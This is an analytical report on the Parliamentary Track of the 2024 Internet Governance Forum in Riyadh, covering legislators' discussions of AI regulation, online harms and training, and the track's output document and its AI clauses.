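# The Parliamentary Track at the 2024 Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh and Its Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence

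## The forum, the Parliamentary Track and the Shura Council

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy, and its Parliamentary Track is the part meant for legislators. At the 2024 forum in Riyadh, the track ran from 16 to 18 December, and more than 90 members of parliament took part. They heard briefings, compared national laws and issued an output document with their recommendations. Among many other recommendations, they asked parliaments to press for an international framework for governing artificial intelligence.

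None of this is binding, but the meeting matters to AI policy because parliaments help put international agreements into effect. Governments negotiate the agreements, but in most countries a parliament has to pass the necessary laws, approve the funding and check whether ministers did what they promised. Legislators often become involved late. At a briefing on the first day, one participant complained that members of parliament cannot act on processes that exclude them or that they have never heard of, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *IGF Parliamentary Track* (2024). The moderator, Sorina Teleanu, had asked how many people in the room knew the acronym WSIS before they arrived. It stands for the World Summit on the Information Society, the UN process that created the IGF. Teleanu counted four people and called that slightly better than expected.

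### What the IGF is and what it can decide

The summit took place between 2003 and 2005. Its closing text, the Tunis Agenda, asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a new forum for policy dialogue, and the IGF first met in the autumn of 2006. The forum is multistakeholder, meaning that companies, civil society groups, engineers and academics take part alongside governments. The Tunis Agenda makes it a non-binding process with no oversight function and no role in the technical running of the internet. It may discuss, publish and, where appropriate, recommend, but it cannot adopt treaties, set technical standards or instruct governments.

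The way the forum produces its main yearly text, the Messages, reflects those limits. According to the IGF's summary report on the Riyadh meeting, each session's organisers pick their own takeaways, the Secretariat edits these into a draft, and the community comments on the draft before the final version appears.

The IGF Secretariat is a small UN staff within the Department of Economic and Social Affairs. The Secretary-General appoints a 40-member Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which works with the Secretariat and develops the programme, and a 15-member Leadership Panel, which has advised on strategy since 2022. Voluntary donations to a trust fund pay for the Secretariat. The host country pays most of the cost of the annual meeting, so the Saudi government was the main funder of the 2024 forum.

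The Riyadh meeting also took place near the end of the IGF's mandate. The UN General Assembly had extended the mandate for ten years in December 2015 and was due to reconsider it in 2025 as part of WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of the World Summit. Muhammadou Kah, the Gambian ambassador who chaired the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, told the legislators that the review was meant to measure progress since 2005, identify what remained undone and plan the next steps.

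### From Berlin to Riyadh

Germany brought legislators into the forum when it hosted the 2019 meeting in Berlin. The German Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy invited them to a special session on 25 November and a programme running through the week (*Save the Date! Global Summit of Parliamentarians during the IGF in Berlin*, 2019). The initiative came from Jimmy Schulz, a member of the Bundestag who died on the day of the special session. In his essay *Germany's host role opportunities* (2019), Schulz wrote that the IGF's steering committee aimed to strengthen the parliamentary side of internet governance.

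Four days later, parliamentarians from 56 countries issued a statement called the "Jimmy Schulz Call", which the IGF published as its *Message from the Meeting of Parliamentarians* (2019). They argued that legislators have a particular responsibility because they write the rules the internet operates under, and must weigh national security against free expression, innovation and growth. They advised parliaments to exchange good practice and to protect human rights in any new security law. They also wanted public hearings where outside experts and civil society could have a say, and proposed an informal parliamentary group that would keep meeting at the IGF.

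For two years, each forum held a single parliamentary roundtable. According to Digital Watch's *Parliamentary roundtable* (2020), the first was meant to link the annual IGF with national, regional and global legislative bodies. In 2021 the IGF expanded the format into a track with preparatory sessions before the annual meeting, and in 2022 and 2023 it added meetings at regional forums. The subjects reflected current concerns: trust during the pandemic in 2020, cyberthreats in 2022 and digital trust in 2023.

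Three bodies organised the 2024 track. The IGF Secretariat gave it a place in the forum's schedule and arranged the regional meetings that led up to it. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the international organisation of national parliaments, brought its links to those parliaments and its own recent work on AI. The third organiser and local host was Saudi Arabia's Shura Council. In the programme, the IGF's *Internet Governance Forum 2024* (2024), they set out four aims:

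- dialogue on science and technology in the UN's development goals
- discussion of what parliaments can do for a safe and ethical digital space
- agreement on parliamentary priorities, and on the skills needed to act on them
- contact with companies, engineers and civil society, including young people

They also announced in advance that the key messages would go into a "formal, action-oriented document". In its invitation letter, the IGF asked parliaments to send, ideally, members of the relevant committees and others who work on digital affairs.

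### The Shura Council

The Shura Council is a consultative assembly whose members are all appointed by the King. King Fahd created it in its present form by royal decree in 1992. The founding text, published by the Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Majlis Ash-Shura Law* (1992), provided for a chairman and sixty members chosen from among scholars and people of knowledge and expertise. The amended article in International IDEA's *Voting method* raises the number to a Speaker and 150 members, at least 20 per cent of them women. The IPU's *Saudi Arabia* lists 151 members, 30 of them women, serving four-year terms. According to Saudipedia's *Shura Council Law in Saudi Arabia*, at least half the members must be new each time the King forms a Council. Before taking their seats, members swear loyalty to their religion, then to the King and country.

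The Council studies and suggests changes to draft laws, treaties and concessions, which take effect only by royal decree. Under the 1992 text, its resolutions go to the Prime Minister, who refers them to the Council of Ministers. A resolution that both councils support comes into force once the King approves it, and the King decides when they disagree. Any ten members may propose a new law or an amendment, which the chairman then submits to the King. King Fahd revised these procedures in 2003 to give the Council more room to propose laws itself, but the King kept the final decision.

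The Shura Council scrutinizes the government by discussing ministries' annual reports. It may also ask the Prime Minister for government documents and request that an official attend a meeting on a matter within that official's responsibility. Its committees meet in private. An elected parliament can usually also vote down a government's bill or budget, and in many countries it can remove the government. Saudi law gives the Council no such powers, and the 1992 law does not list the state budget among the Council's subjects.

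The output document's signatories commit themselves to act through legislation, oversight and budget allocation. The host assembly, Saudi Arabia's Shura Council, has an advisory role in legislation, limited oversight powers and no vote on the budget. It has been a member of the IPU, a fellow organiser, since 2003. Qatar's Shura Council sent two members, according to its *Shura Council Participates in Parliamentary Track at Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh* (2024), and the second deputy chair of Bahrain's Shura Council was among the listed speakers. Rights groups and UN officials addressed at length the wider dispute over Saudi Arabia as host.

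### Who took part

According to the IGF's summary report, over 90 parliamentarians from more than 35 countries attended the track on site and online, along with the European Parliament and the Pan-African Parliament. They met in nine sessions, which the programme lists as a keynote, seven working sessions and a closing roundtable in the main hall.

In its participation statistics, the IGF (2024) states that about 2 per cent of registered participants described themselves as members of parliament, and that they came from 27 countries. Two per cent of 11,749 registrations is roughly 235 people, which is more legislators than the summary report gives, but from fewer countries. The IGF does not reconcile the two counts. Some legislators may have registered for the forum without attending the track, which would explain the higher number of people but not the lower number of countries. By either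 count, fewer countries were represented than the 56 in Berlin.

The IGF's list of speakers includes legislators from Argentina, Egypt, Germany, Namibia, Nigeria, Norway and Pakistan, as well as a member of the European Parliament. Two members of Armenia's National Assembly also attended, according to the Internet Society NGO's *19th Annual Internet Governance Forum (IGF)*. The list of speakers does not show who stayed away, and there appears to be no public list of everyone who attended.

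Legislators were a small part of a very large event. The table sets the track beside the forum as a whole.

| | Parliamentary Track | Whole forum |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | over 90, on site and online | 7,343 on site, over 2,800 online |
| Countries | more than 35 | 144 (on site) |
| Sessions | 9 | 307 |

The on-site figure counts people who collected a badge. A draft that the IGF (2024) issued on the forum's last day put it at 7,194, a number still in circulation. In their foreword to the summary report, the Saudi hosts wrote that 11,000 people from 170 countries attended in person, which is well above the badge count and close to the number of registrations. Governments supplied 48 per cent of participants, a sharp rise since the 2023 meeting in Kyoto, and civil society supplied 12 per cent. Half of all participants came from the Asia-Pacific region and only 2 per cent from Latin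 America and the Caribbean.

### The texts and meetings behind the track

Latin American legislators had done much of their work on AI earlier in the year. On 13 and 14 June 2024, Argentina's Chamber of Deputies and the IGF held a regional summit of parliamentarians on artificial intelligence in Buenos Aires. The IGF said the summit aimed for a common regional position on AI and for regulatory frameworks that would encourage responsible innovation while protecting fundamental rights. Further activities with Chile's National Congress followed in Santiago in November. Legislators also met at the Central Asian forum in Uzbekistan, the West African forum in Senegal and the African forum in Ethiopia, where the agenda included AI regulation, data governance and digital transformation. The organisers in Riyadh set aside a session on the first afternoon for reports from the regional tracks, so that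 these could shape the priorities for the rest of the programme.

Three recent texts gave the legislators common ground. The broadest was the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted at the Summit of the Future in New York in September 2024. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, and one of its five objectives is the international governance of AI. For that objective, states agreed to create an independent scientific panel to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and to start a global dialogue on AI governance among governments and other parties. The other four objectives cover digital divides, the digital economy, a safe online space that respects human rights, and data governance. Isabel de Sola, from the office of the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, told the legislators that the Compact refreshed the World Summit's agenda without replacing it.

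The second text was the parliaments' own resolution, "The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy, human rights and the rule of law", which the IPU's 149th Assembly adopted in October 2024. It calls on parliaments to develop legal frameworks for the responsible creation and use of AI. Its rapporteurs were Michelle Rempel Garner of Canada and Neema Lugangira of Tanzania. Between January and March that year, the IPU, UNESCO and the IGF Secretariat had run three online workshops for members and parliamentary staff on recent advances in AI, its effects on society and the international response. The workshops informed the draft that the IPU debated in the spring.

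The IPU published the third text, its *Guidelines for AI in parliaments*, in the same month as the Riyadh meeting. The guidelines are meant to help parliaments, as users of AI, decide where it could assist their own work, what risks it brings and how to manage them. The IPU has also published a collection of use cases. The output document cites both the guidelines and the IPU's text on regulating AI in society. It includes a request for the IPU to report to the next forum's Parliamentary Track, in Norway in June 2025, on what parliaments had done with the two texts.

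## What the transcripts show about AI, online harms and digital law

The fullest record of the Riyadh discussions is a set of live captions that the UN published as transcripts. The IGF states at the top of each that it may contain errors or gaps and is not authoritative. Several legislators spoke Arabic or Spanish, and where the English interpretation failed, the captioner left a gap. The transcript of the keynote session, the Internet Governance Forum's *How to navigate an era of digital transformation* (2024), includes only the opening greeting of the speech by Mishal Al-Sulami, the Shura Council's deputy speaker.

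Other errors affect who said what. In the same transcript, the captioner wrote ITU (International Telecommunication Union) where the head of the IPU clearly meant his own organisation, so the IPU's resolution on AI seems to be the ITU's. In the Internet Governance Forum's transcript of the closing roundtable, an Armenian legislator's remarks about Armenia's borders and advisory councils are attributed to a Saudi and a Pakistani member. These look like ordinary captioning faults, unlike the editing of another session's transcript, which became part of the dispute over the host country. Summaries such as Digital Watch's *Leading the digital transformation journey* help identify speakers, but the transcripts are closer to what people said.

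### Changes to the programme

The advance programme, the Internet Governance Forum's *Building a Multistakeholder Digital Future* (2024), listed a keynote by Maria Ressa, the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize laureate and co-chair of the IGF's Leadership Panel. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, Secretary-General of the ITU, spoke instead. Ressa's name is still in the transcript's title, but the Forum's revised listing has only Bogdan-Martin's. Neither gives a reason for the change.

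Bogdan-Martin talked mostly about access and skills. She said mobile networks cover about 95 per cent of the planet, yet 2.6 billion people have never been connected. She described others as "underconnected", because their service is slow or too expensive, or offers little that is relevant to them or in their language. She wanted AI algorithms to produce equity, not bias, and described an ITU coalition that offers AI training. She did not discuss disinformation, which several legislators later raised as a priority.

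Session 3 also differed from its description. The organisers had promised a company that develops large AI systems and researches the safety and social effects of its own models. The panellists were Ivana Bartoletti of the IT services company Wipro, Basma Ammari of Meta and Fuad Siddiqui of the consultancy EY. Meta develops large models, but Ammari works on public policy. Nobody on the panel presented research on how a model behaves or explained how a developer tests one for dangerous abilities.

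### New AI laws or existing ones

Bartoletti opened Session 3 by urging legislators not to rush into regulating AI. In the transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *Researching at the frontier* (2024), she argues that laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and liability already apply to AI. Many of AI's harms fall on individuals, through the use of their data or decisions about them, and those laws exist to protect individuals. A parliament should therefore check what its existing laws cover before writing new ones.

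She also wanted companies to practise privacy by design, which means building in protections from the start. A company that uses AI to choose whom to hire or house should know what the tool does, check its accuracy, look for bias in the data and be open about how it works. She admitted this is harder with large language models, and asked what privacy by design would mean for them. This is a significant gap because generative AI was the organisers' main reason for holding the session.

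Bartoletti called the European Union's AI Act a good but imperfect step, and said it mainly requires companies to show that they have done their checks before they sell a product. She later told the legislators to decide which risks worried them and then choose between amending old laws and passing new ones.

Ammari agreed that existing rules should cover much of what needs regulating, but she was mainly concerned that strict new ones would slow innovation. She wanted principles-based rules, which set broad duties such as fairness and let companies work out how to meet them. She also asked for risk-based rules, which place heavier duties on more dangerous uses. When the moderator asked her to choose between the two, she picked principles and then said they go together.

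Much of her case rested on Meta's practice of releasing language models for others to build on. She said this was not completely altruistic, because when more people from more countries work on a model, it becomes fairer and more representative, and Meta gets a better model. A participant from Cuba said the country had collected national data but lacked the computing capacity to use it. An open model is of limited help to such a country. Open release also carries a safety risk that the panel did not mention, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded or make them keep its safeguards.

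Ammari also said that Meta had an agreement with the US government's safety institute and released nothing before it passed the institute's checks. This would be an important safeguard, but the claim is unconfirmed. She gave no date or terms for the agreement, and nobody followed up in the part of the discussion that survives in English.

Siddiqui had less to say about law. He proposed that countries build an "intelligence grid", similar to an electricity grid, with networks to move data, computing centres to store and process it, and software to control the whole system. He gave examples from farming advice and from oil wells, where AI monitoring had reduced disruption and site visits. His most useful point for legislators was that proving an AI system works on its own is not enough. Someone also has to see how it works alongside everything else, because, like a drug, it may work well alone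 and still react badly with another. He described a government client that was setting up an observatory to study how new technology, including autonomous AI, affects its departments.

The legislators wanted more practical answers. An Egyptian member with over 30 years in the technology industry said Egypt was debating whether to pass an AI act or adopt a looser framework. She said the minister wanted an act, while industry preferred a framework because an act takes so long to amend. She leaned towards good data laws plus some ethical rules, and asked whether people would have to give up their privacy to benefit from AI. Bartoletti's reply is garbled in the captions, but she seems to have told legislators not to believe anyone who says they must choose between privacy and the benefits of AI.

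A Romanian senator with a doctorate in applied mathematics said that most expertise on AI lies outside parliament, and asked how companies could help. Bartoletti answered that companies can supply technical knowledge, but that deciding what a country should look like in 20 years is a legislator's job. This division of labour is fair in principle, but a parliament that relies on companies for technical advice may find it hard to tell when the advice serves the company.

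The Cuban participant also asked how to enforce privacy laws that a country already has, and got no direct answer. Bartoletti suggested funding research into how to monitor algorithms and check them again ten years later. Such research may help eventually, but a regulator handling a complaint now needs staff, legal powers and access to the system.

Another participant asked how a parliament could make sure that an algorithm does not discriminate when companies guard it like gold. Ammari recommended digitising national archives so that models could learn from local language and culture. This might make a model more representative, but it would not let anyone inspect it. In Session 7 that afternoon, Olga Skorokhodova of Google said that full disclosure would reveal commercial secrets. She expected companies to disclose more over time, and pointed out that YouTube users can turn off recommendations.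 Neither company offered regulators confidential access, which would have allowed an inspection while protecting trade secrets.

### Testing the argument on a hiring tool

Bartoletti's example of AI in recruitment shows how far existing law might apply. Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, and the software ranks women lower because the employer mostly hired men in the past. In a country with laws on discrimination and data protection, a rejected applicant may have a claim against the employer. The data protection authority may also be able to ask how the employer used her data.

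Both routes depend on someone noticing the problem. An applicant sees only her own rejection and may not know that software ranked her. The pattern appears across hundreds of applications, and the employer and the software company hold those records. Depending on the country, the law may also place no duty on the software company, and may not require anyone to test the tool before using it.

A harm can therefore be illegal under existing law and still go undetected. A parliament could fix much of this without a general AI act, by passing a short amendment that requires employers to tell applicants about the software and vendors to test it for bias. The amendment would still be a new rule for AI, much like the pre-sale check that Bartoletti described in the European law, so the two sides in Riyadh were closer than they sounded.

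### The same argument in Session 7

In the afternoon, a legislator from Bahrain described facing a dilemma, because the companies had spent the morning saying that no regulation was needed and now UNESCO was explaining how to regulate. This overstated the morning's argument, since Bartoletti had praised the EU act. Catherine Mumma, a Kenyan senator, asked whether it was too early to define an AI law, and whether parliaments would do better to strengthen laws against particular harms, such as child abuse.

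Cedric Wachholz of UNESCO had told the session that there is no single right approach. In the transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *Building parliamentary capacity to effectively shape the digital realm* (2024), he says that UNESCO distinguishes nine approaches, of which the captions contain eight:

- broad ethical principles
- technical standards
- flexible and experimental rules
- changes to existing laws
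- transparency and access to information
- duties that depend on the level of risk
- protection of human rights
- liability and penalties for misuse

He said most countries will mix several of these. He advised legislators to first establish a reason to act, such as a public problem or a threat to rights, and then check which legal tools are available and whether a new rule would be legally, politically and administratively feasible.

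The other panellists also looked for a middle way. Franz von Weizsäcker, of the German development agency GIZ, suggested strict rules for high-risk uses, such as handling a whole population's biometric data, and lighter ones for start-ups. Becky Burr, a board member of ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses, recalled the same argument over online privacy in the 1990s. She warned that a law about one specific technology could be out of date the day it is signed, and preferred principles for the riskiest areas. Skorokhodova said that AI was too important to leave unregulated or to regulate badly.

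Wachholz was surprised to hear that companies had opposed regulation, because in his experience they want clarity. He described a European country that had invited firms to supply AI for its education system and tried to set rules only after privacy problems appeared. The firms objected that the government was changing the rules partway through. His example is a good argument against waiting too long, though it also shows that some problems become clear only once people use a system.

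A Saudi participant listed the country's data protection law and several data policies, and said it had drafts on AI but no agreement on whether to approve them. Skorokhodova said she had met the Saudi Data and AI Authority that morning, and that it preferred technical standards to hard regulation.

### Online harms and free expression

The panel for Session 5 also changed from the Internet Governance Forum's advance listing, which had a different moderator and an unconfirmed speaker from the United Arab Emirates. David Alamos of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism moderated instead, and members of the Saudi and Bahraini Shura Councils joined the panel.

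In the transcript of the Internet Governance Forum's *Collaborative approaches to address online harms* (2024), Jordan Hadfield of the FBI described an international task force on crimes against children. More than 70 countries have taken part, and its members include police, prosecutors and companies. He said investigators often cannot access material they have legal authority to see, and named end-to-end encryption as one of the challenges. The day before, Lina Gálvez Muñoz, a member of the European Parliament, had said her colleagues were struggling to reconcile privacy with a proposed law on child sexual abuse.

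Brendan Dowling, Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs, defended his country's ban on social media accounts for people under 16. He said platforms had had 20 years to deal with online harm and had put profit first. The law makes platforms responsible for keeping children off, and the government had 12 months to work out how. A participant from Argentina said young people also have rights and asked how Australia had consulted them. Dowling cited long-standing community concern and promised consultation on how to carry out the ban, but did not say that young people had helped decide whether to have one.

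Auhoud Al-Shehail, of the Saudi Shura Council, traced her country's approach to an anti-cybercrime law that the Council first proposed in 2007. She said people disagree about what online harm means and the meaning keeps changing. Her Bahraini counterpart, Jehad Alfadhel, wanted laws to leave more of the detail to ministers, who can update rules faster than a parliament can amend a law. She also said Bahrain's Shura Council had proposed a law on AI, and a legislator from Algeria said a bill was before a committee there.

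A member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, asked how a legislature could guarantee that a law against "harm", as distinct from crime, would not restrict free expression (the transcript reads "freedom of exhibition"). Al-Shehail replied that "there are no guarantees in life" and that one person's freedom ends where another's begins. Someone still has to decide where that point is. If the law leaves harm undefined and ministers fill in the details, the government can decide it without a public debate.

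Hadfield said that agents check whether the US Constitution protects a statement before they act on it. Dowling said that Australia's online safety laws go through parliamentary review and can be challenged in court. Nighat Dad, another Oversight Board member and a digital rights advocate from Pakistan, said that many governments were departing from human rights standards and should be held to account as much as companies. Nobody in the English transcript discussed how Saudi courts had applied the 2007 law.

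Dad gave an example of how moderation goes wrong. Meta had been removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to refer to people on its lists of dangerous individuals. After a year of study, the board told the company to stop assuming that such posts always break its rules, because the word has different meanings in different places. A Nigerian legislator argued that some material that passes as harmless in Europe or America does damage in Africa. Both speakers objected to a single global standard, but Dad's objection would lead to fewer removals and the legislator's to more.

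Legislators worried about disinformation for different reasons. At the roundtable, Pakistani senator Palwasha Khan said that false stories could bring people onto the streets, and that her country planned an AI policy for early 2025. Sigbjørn Gjelsvik of Norway described a strategy to make the public more resistant to disinformation, and said that Norway opposed internet shutdowns. Tobias Bacherle, a German legislator, had warned the day before against banning the messaging service Telegram, saying that many young people use such platforms the way their elders use newspapers and television.

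### Regional priorities and harmonised law

The table lists the main priorities that speakers named in Session 2, according to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, *What are parliamentary priorities in the digital sphere today* (2024). No English-language report from the Central Asian track survives.

| Speaker | Main priorities |
|---|---|
| Shuaib Afolabi Salisu, Nigeria, for Africa | affordable access and electricity; education; laws that lag behind technology |
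| Martín Yeza, Argentina, for Latin America | infrastructure; the state's legitimacy as a regulator; the gender gap; laws that adapt |
| Muneer Soroor, Bahrain | flexible laws; privacy; cybersecurity; training for legislators |
| Lina Gálvez Muñoz, European Parliament | rural access; online violence against women; disinformation; skills |

AI was one of many topics, and the African members gave it lower priority than electricity and the price of data. It got more attention when the speakers turned to cooperation. Yeza worried that companies would move to whichever country had the weakest rules. The captions are unclear at this point, but he seems to have argued that weak rules do not attract investment anyway, because Chile regulates more than Argentina and receives more money for AI. Comparing two countries cannot show that regulation caused the difference. Gálvez agreed with him, saying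 that businesses would rather deal with one European directive than with 27 national ones.

Salisu wanted technology-neutral laws that restrict certain uses, so that parliaments would not have to start again when quantum computing arrives. Mumma asked for a minimum code of ethics for everyone who operates digital technology, and wondered whether the IPU or the UN should write it. The moderator liked the idea and suggested adding it to a survey of participants. The idea came up again in the closing session, where legislators proposed changes to the draft output document.

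In Session 7, von Weizsäcker gave the best evidence of how hard harmonisation is. The African Union has a common framework for data policy, and 22 of its 55 member states had asked for help in applying it. Nine had assessed their progress, and a few were drafting laws. He thought the effort worthwhile because a large company may withdraw its service from a small country that regulates alone, while a group of countries can bargain. But he noted that Europe's law concentrates on risk and African debates lean towards growth, so even willing partners may want different rules.

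At the roundtable, almost everyone favoured closer cooperation. Gjelsvik proposed a permanent global network of parliamentarians, Khan offered to suggest a digital forum to the chairman of her Senate, and Eisa AlOtaiby of the Saudi Shura Council suggested councils that bring legislators together with other sectors. Pamela Calletti of Argentina argued that countries cannot govern AI responsibly until they govern data. Most of the proposals were for more meetings, and no speaker named a specific legal provision that the countries should all adopt.

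### Youth and training

Young people had their own session, the Internet Governance Forum's *Leading the digital transformation journey* (2024). Duaa Albalawi, who had led a delegation to the G20's youth summit, presented its requests on AI: a single framework for auditing AI systems, a fair transition for workers, and national commissions to study AI's effects and propose rules. An audit framework would have answered some of the morning's questions about access to algorithms, but the legislators asked mostly about voting ages and youth parliaments. Sahar Albazar of Egypt said she was working on an AI governance bill and consulting companies, experts and civil society.

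Albalawi also wanted governments to pay young people for advising them, and Ihita Gangavarapu of India's youth IGF asked for consultations that affect the resulting law. Bacherle supported funding for travel and online participation. Without that funding, the young people who take part will tend to be those who can afford it.

Legislators agreed most about training. In Session 7, Mumma said that over 95 per cent of legislators did not understand the technical side, and that health and finance committees needed training as much as technology committees did. Alhagie Mbow of the Gambia, a software developer, said that bills stall for a long time because members do not understand them. An Egyptian member complained that she knew of many training programmes for governments but none for parliaments.

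UNESCO planned a 12-hour online course for parliamentarians by mid-2025, and ICANN had trained almost 30 members of parliament in Rwanda that July. Google had run seven academies that year for policymakers in emerging markets, covering both the uses of AI and its regulation. Free training is useful to a parliament with a small budget, but Google was teaching lawmakers how to regulate its own products, and no one in the session raised this conflict of interest. According to Digital Watch's *Fostering Inclusive Digital Innovation and Transformation*, Session 4 dealt more broadly with digital skills and unequal access, with speakers from the UN Development Programme, Italy's digital agency and a federation of engineers.

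### AI risks that the legislators did not discuss

The AI risks that came up most were bias, loss of privacy, deepfakes, disinformation, unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor countries. In the English transcripts of the keynote, the roundtable and Sessions 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, nobody discussed whether people could lose control of very capable AI systems, whether a model might deceive the people testing it, or whether AI could be used to make biological or chemical weapons. Some of these subjects may have come up in speeches that the captioner missed.

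In Session 2, a legislator who had helped negotiate the EU's AI Act said that each country can regulate AI's everyday effects in its own way, but that national law is not enough for dangers such as military use and cyberattacks. The legislator asked how parliaments should balance the two. Salisu answered that AI can be used for deadly purposes and compared it with genetic modification, where scientists and governments had agreed to allow only certain uses. He thought such limits had to be global. Gálvez said that Europe should evaluate its laws on both counts, then moved on to employment, science and quantum computing.

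## What the output document asks for and what came of it

The legislators' recommendations are in the IGF's three-page *Output document from the Parliamentary Track* (2024), dated 18 December. It is easy to confuse with two other texts from the same week, the Riyadh IGF Messages and the Saudi government's Riyadh Declaration. All three cover AI and none is binding, but different people wrote them for different purposes.

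### The Messages and the Riyadh Declaration

The Messages come from the forum as a whole, not only from its legislators. The IGF (2024) put nine of them under the heading of governing AI. One repeats a remark by Wipro's Ivana Bartoletti at the forum that governing AI is not a "nice to have". Another covers the whole life of an AI system and the responsibilities of developers, operators, users and governments when it causes harm. The Messages also call for clear, unified AI safety standards and recommend that cybercrime laws protect human rights. The parliamentarians' text has nothing as specific on any of these points.

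The Riyadh Declaration is the host government's own text. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) announced it on the first day of the main programme in *Saudi Arabia Announces Riyadh Declaration for Inclusive, Innovative and Impactful AI* (2024). The full version, MCIT's *Riyadh Declaration* (2024), ends "Adopted in Riyadh in December 2024", but it lists no signatories and does not state who adopted it.

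The Declaration gives about as much space to digital identity as to AI, despite the title of the announcement. The ministry wants everyone to have a secure digital ID by 2030 and proposes an index of how many people actively use one. The ministry presents Absher, the Saudi government's own platform, as a benchmark. A third part, on online safety, supports age-verification technology and policies against disinformation. The parliamentarians' document does not mention the Declaration or digital identity.

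The two texts are closest on international rules for AI. The ministry calls for a "cohesive international oversight framework" with shared standards, audits and transparency. The parliamentarians also want an international framework but do not say what it should contain.

### How staff and legislators drafted the document

Staff of the IPU and the IGF Secretariat wrote the first draft, based on the discussions of 16 December and the following morning. They shared it on the afternoon of 17 December, shortly before the track's closing session. The transcript of that session, the IGF's *Closing remarks and key messages from the Parliamentary Track* (2024), records Andy Richardson of the IPU acknowledging that some members had not seen the draft. He had already received suggestions by email, and he and Celine Bal of the IGF Secretariat took more from the floor.

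The first draft does not appear to be public, but many of the comments match the final text.

| Comment from the floor | Where it appears in the final text |
|---|---|
| Cite the IPU's charter on science and technology as well as its AI resolution | Preamble |
| Mention inequality among workers, not only the gender gap | Preamble |
| Mention disinformation, cybersecurity, data governance and technology's carbon footprint | Preamble, which refers to the "climate emergency" |
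| Work on a minimum code of ethics for all countries, based on human rights | 1d |
| Share strategies, guidance and good practice on digital legislation | 2d |
| Collect the training on offer and send it to parliaments | 4a |
| Send the results to the heads of parliaments | 6c, through a conference of speakers |

The evidence of influence is strongest for the first two rows, because the speakers described what the draft lacked. One said it referred only to the IPU's resolution, and an Argentine member said it treated inequality only as a gender gap. The final versions of 1d and 2d closely match what another legislator said, which also suggests influence but does not prove it. Catherine Mumma of Kenya had proposed a minimum code of ethics the day before, so the staff may already have been working on it. The case for 6c is weaker still, since Richardson replied that the IPU was going to inform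 the speakers anyway.

Some suggestions did not make it into the document. The Argentine member wanted it to put human dignity at the centre of regulation and to mention AI's potential to reduce carbon emissions. Another legislator proposed mapping what each parliament needed and what others could offer.

The transcript records no vote. Nobody read out the amendments or asked for objections, and the session ended before the staff had worked all the comments into the text. The document is written on behalf of the "parliamentarians taking part" but doesn't list their names. It is safer to treat it as the staff's summary of the discussions, which members could correct, than as a text that each of the 90 or more legislators approved. The closing roundtable took place a day after the drafting session. The roundtable's most concrete proposal, Sigbjørn Gjelsvik's permanent global network of parliamentarians,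 is not in the document.

On 19 December, Latifa Al-Abdulkarim of the Saudi Shura Council presented the whole forum with five actions for parliamentarians: collaboration, investment in digital skills, inclusivity, flexible lawmaking and oversight, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Closing Ceremony* (2024). Much of her speech followed the document closely, but her description of oversight was milder. The document calls on parliaments to hold the executive to account through hearings, questions to ministers and debates. Al-Abdulkarim spoke of working "in alignment with executive bodies" to prevent gaps in governance, which is closer to her Council's advisory role.

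### The eight paragraphs

Eight numbered paragraphs follow the preamble and contain 28 requests. Of these, 26 are lettered items, and the other two are in paragraphs 7 and 8. The first three paragraphs are addressed to parliaments and contain 16 of the requests.

Paragraph 1 covers global cooperation. Besides its clauses on AI and the code of ethics, it asks parliaments to take part in the main international meetings of 2025, support the IGF and argue for more resources for it. Paragraph 2 covers regional work, such as choosing shared priorities from the Global Digital Compact and exploring laws that work across borders.

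Paragraph 3, the longest, deals with how parliaments work. It recommends that they question governments about their progress on the Compact, improve their own digital skills and take account of outside views when drafting laws. It also covers online violence against women, faster lawmaking and preparation for future technologies. One item recommends compensation for young people who sit on advisory councils, in direct response to a request from the youth session.

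The other paragraphs address organisations outside parliament:

- The IGF should list the training available to parliaments, offer them its experts and add parliamentary tracks to more regional and national meetings (paragraph 4).
- UN organisations should invest in training, tell parliaments about international processes, report on progress and involve parliaments in their work (paragraph 5).
- The IPU should help write guidelines on digital skills, report on AI and take the results to the world's speakers of parliament (paragraph 6).
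- National parliaments, UN organisations and everyone else involved should report their progress and obstacles to the IGF and the IPU (paragraph 7).
- The IGF and the IPU should compile those reports and present the result in Norway in June 2025 (paragraph 8).

Few of the requests have a deadline and none has a numerical target, so a parliament could claim to be "exploring" common regulatory frameworks after a single meeting. Paragraphs 7 and 8 were important because they were the only general way to find out whether anyone had acted on the rest.

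### The clauses on AI

The preamble describes AI as "too important not to regulate" and too important not to regulate well. Olga Skorokhodova of Google had said nearly the same thing in Session 7 that afternoon. The staff had based their first draft on earlier sessions, so they may have added the line after hearing her, or taken it from elsewhere. The line commits the parliamentarians to some regulation of AI, but it does not settle the argument in the sessions over whether to write new laws or rely on existing ones, and both sides could accept it.

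Clause 1b, the most ambitious, asks parliaments to work with their own governments, or with their region, to "push for consensus among UN Member States" on an international governance framework for AI. This is a realistic role because parliaments can put pressure on the ministers who negotiate. But the clause leaves out almost everything a government would need to know before negotiating, including whether the framework should be binding, which AI systems it should cover and who would check compliance. A government that wants a treaty with inspections and one that wants a short list of voluntary principles could both claim to be following it.

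Clause 1c asks parliaments to exchange information about how they are reviewing and updating their AI laws. This is easier to do and could help small parliaments learn from another country's bill before drafting their own. Clause 6b asks the IPU to report on its AI resolution and guidelines.

The only other request that mentions AI is 1a, and only because one of the meetings it recommends is called the AI for Good Global Summit. That makes four requests out of 28, or three without the summit. A broader count could add the code of ethics for new technologies, agile lawmaking and preparation for future technologies, for a total of seven. Four requests (3b, 4a, 5a and 6a) concern training and digital skills, as many as mention AI by name. This fits Richardson's summary in the closing session, where he named parliamentary capacity and AI as the two big themes. The document is about digital policy,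 with AI as a prominent part, so calling it "AI-focused" is misleading.

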